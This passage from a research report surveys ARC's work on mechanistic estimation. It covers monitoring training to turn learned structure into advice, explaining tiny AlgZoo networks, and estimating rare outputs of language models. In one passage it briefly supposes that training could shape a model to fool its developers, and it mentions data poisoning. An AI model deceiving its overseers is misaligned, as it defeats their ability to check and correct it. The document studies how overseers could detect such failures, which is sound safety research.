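One ARC researcher first replied that a formal framework for explaining neural networks would be valuable even without Matolcsi's specific applications, and that it made sense to build it before dealing with empirical regularities. After more discussion, the researcher conceded that no realistic alignment application could avoid empirical regularities, because any model with serious alignment problems will have learned from real data. The researcher then thought both problems were worth working on in parallel.

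In 2026 a researcher who had rejoined ARC gave bolder answers, saying that ARC now aims to explain everything in a purely computational system and to accept brute facts only about data from an unknown source. For example, it should be possible to predict how much losing the queen reduces a chess program's chance of beating a particular opponent, and to do so more accurately than by playing a number of games.

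On this view, ARC no longer needs to decide which parts of a network deserve an explanation. A network with a trillion parameters should have a single explanation of roughly a trillion parameters that helps an estimator answer typical questions about the network. For a very specific question that takes n bits to state, the estimator may need another n bits of advice. The explanation should leave out details without structure, which the estimator handles by computing for longer.

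For real data, the researcher proposed learning simple facts about the inputs, such as that "Obama" follows "Barack", and deriving the network's behaviour from them. A method biased towards simple facts would not learn that a given model always behaves well, because that claim is about as complicated as the model itself. The same approach would cover outside tools, for example by learning that a calculator gives accurate results. ARC would still have to decide which facts about the data to learn, and the researcher acknowledged that ARC had given this area less attention.

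These replies answer the objection about brute facts in principle, but they make the first step much more ambitious, as the researcher acknowledged. If ARC can't explain purely computational systems, it can no longer attribute the failure to empirical regularities. Reversible circuits are purely computational, so they test the part of the programme that the rest now depends on.

Michael Winer, another of ARC's researchers, adds a reason it is safe to use samples to learn about the data. Training may have shaped a model to fool its developers, but apart from deliberate data poisoning, nobody has shaped the world's data to fool them. In Winer's simplest example, the inputs follow a normal distribution with a known variance and an unknown mean. One can estimate the mean from samples and then calculate the model's average output mechanistically. If the model outputs 1 when its input exceeds 3,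 and the true mean and variance are 0 and 1, then with many samples this gives about 1/69 of the squared error of averaging the model's outputs on the same samples. The advantage depends on knowing the shape of the distribution, which nobody knows for real text.

### Watching the training

A finished network, like a disguised circuit, may give no usable clue to how it works, but developers can record how training produced it. In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, Winer describes how ARC hopes to use this:

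1. Monitor the training to detect structure as it enters the weights.
2. Convert that structure into advice for a mechanistic estimator.
3. Use the estimator and a description of the inputs to estimate the probability of a catastrophic failure.
4. Train the model to make this estimate acceptably small.

Winer proposes that whenever the model learns a fact, the advice should come to contain it too. Suppose a model learns that some chemicals improve refrigerators but destroy the ozone layer, and its developers don't know this. An estimator with the same knowledge as the model could recognise that a plan to use those chemicals is harmful.

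Under ARC's version of the matching sampling principle for trained networks, every training algorithm should have an explaining algorithm that receives the same random choices, takes at most a constant multiple of the training time, and produces advice that lets an estimator match sampling on average. If explaining takes as long as training, the total time doubles, which ARC considers well worth it to avoid a catastrophe.

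Unlike the verifier for circuits, the estimator does not have to check its advice. Suppose a training procedure draws 1,000 random networks and keeps the one with the highest average output. If the averages follow a normal distribution, the highest will typically be about 3.2 standard deviations above the mean, with no structural reason. Someone who watched the selection can report this high average but may have no short way to prove it to someone who sees only the chosen network. ARC allows the advice to state it without proof.

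Access to the whole training process may be hard to get. Matolcsi pointed out that a company might keep adapting a model it first trained years earlier, before anyone was recording its structure. ARC might then have to ask the company to train a new model from scratch.

ARC has made partial progress on a network with one very wide hidden layer, in which only the second layer's weights are trained. Cumulant propagation isn't expected to work here, because the high-order cumulants may be the largest after training. The advice is instead the coefficients of a polynomial that approximates the network's output before the final activation function. ARC believes an algorithm can learn these coefficients alongside gradient descent. In 2025, ARC was still looking for an efficient way to sum the infinite series that turns them into an estimate.

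The plan to watch training has a clear motivation, but ARC does not yet fully understand any non-trivial case of turning structure into advice.

### Networks with fewer than 1,500 parameters

In January 2026, ARC's *AlgZoo* presented a collection of trained networks with 8 to 1,408 parameters. Their tasks have exact definitions and random inputs, which avoids the problem of real data. ARC spent the most time on recurrent networks that find the position of the second-largest number in a sequence. These networks read one number at a time and update a small set of neurons after each. The table shows the results for three of them.

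| Parameters | Length of sequence | Accuracy | Accuracy of a version built by hand | Mechanistic estimate of accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 99.99% | 100% | much more efficient than sampling |
| 32 | 3 | 98.5% | 99.99% | about as efficient as sampling |
| 432 | 10 | 95.3% | 99%, with more neurons | none that matches sampling |

With two inputs, a and b, the second-largest is the smaller one. The hand-built version gives the first position a score of b − a and the second a − b, and chooses the higher score. The trained network does nearly the same. The difference between its scores has the form pa − qb, where p and q are positive and take different values in six regions of the input plane. In four regions, it matters only which of p and q is larger. In the other two, they must be almost equal, and training has made them equal to within about one part in 2,000. The network therefore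 makes mistakes only when the inputs are very close together, about once in 13,000 attempts. Measuring an error rate this low by sampling would take tens of thousands of runs.

ARC also tests whether an explanation is complete by counting bits of surprise. The total includes the surprise from each check in the explanation that could easily have failed, plus any surprise that remains about the network's accuracy. The explanation is complete if this total is no more than the number of bits of selection that training applied. For the smallest network, checking the signs and sizes of weights adds 14 bits, comparing p with q in four regions adds 4, and confirming the two near-equalities adds 22. ARC considers 40 bits a plausible amount of selection, so it regards this network as fully understood.

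That method amounts to checking every region, and the number of regions grows exponentially with sequence length. For the 32-parameter network, ARC used approximate symmetries to reduce the work, and it thinks it more or less understands the result. With 432 parameters, checking every region is no longer practical.

ARC found recognisable parts in the larger network. One of its 16 neurons approximately tracks the largest number so far, excluding the latest number, and others track the largest number with one earlier number left out. These features are useful because if leaving out a number lowers the maximum, that number was the largest and the new maximum is the second-largest. ARC used this idea to build its own network with 22 neurons. But ARC could analyse only five of the trained network's neurons in this way, and it did not account for the errors in its approximations.

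The standard for a mechanistic estimate is modest. Running the network on 1,000 random sequences takes about 3 million multiplications and measures its accuracy to within about 0.7 percentage points. ARC would consider matching sampling mechanistically on most of the larger networks in the collection a major breakthrough, and has posed the 432-parameter network as a public challenge. Readers have since described what more of the neurons do, partly by observing them on many inputs. One reader was told in reply that a mechanistic estimate would have to deduce such correlations from the weights.

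### Rare outputs of language models

Researchers have also tried estimators on trained transformers, where a partial understanding might be enough to improve on sampling. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, compared two approaches on small language models with formally specified inputs. Importance sampling searches for inputs that produce the rare output, then corrects for having searched. Activation extrapolation fits a probability distribution to the model's scores for possible outputs and extends it to events too rare to observe. Both did better than ordinary sampling, but importance sampling did better than activation extrapolation, which is closer to ARC's aims. ARC then moved to theoretical work on simpler, random networks, according to the talk *Low probability estimation*.

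*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) studies how to estimate probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. It finds a weakness in methods that first transform a model's activations to remove the correlations between them. Uncorrelated activations can still depend on each other, and language models occasionally produce extreme activations whose effects can survive the transformation. As a result, these methods mainly overestimate the probability of rare events. In a random circuit that mixes well, treating the outputs for a few inputs as independent causes almost no error, but in these trained models the presumption of independence is already unreliable for the activations.
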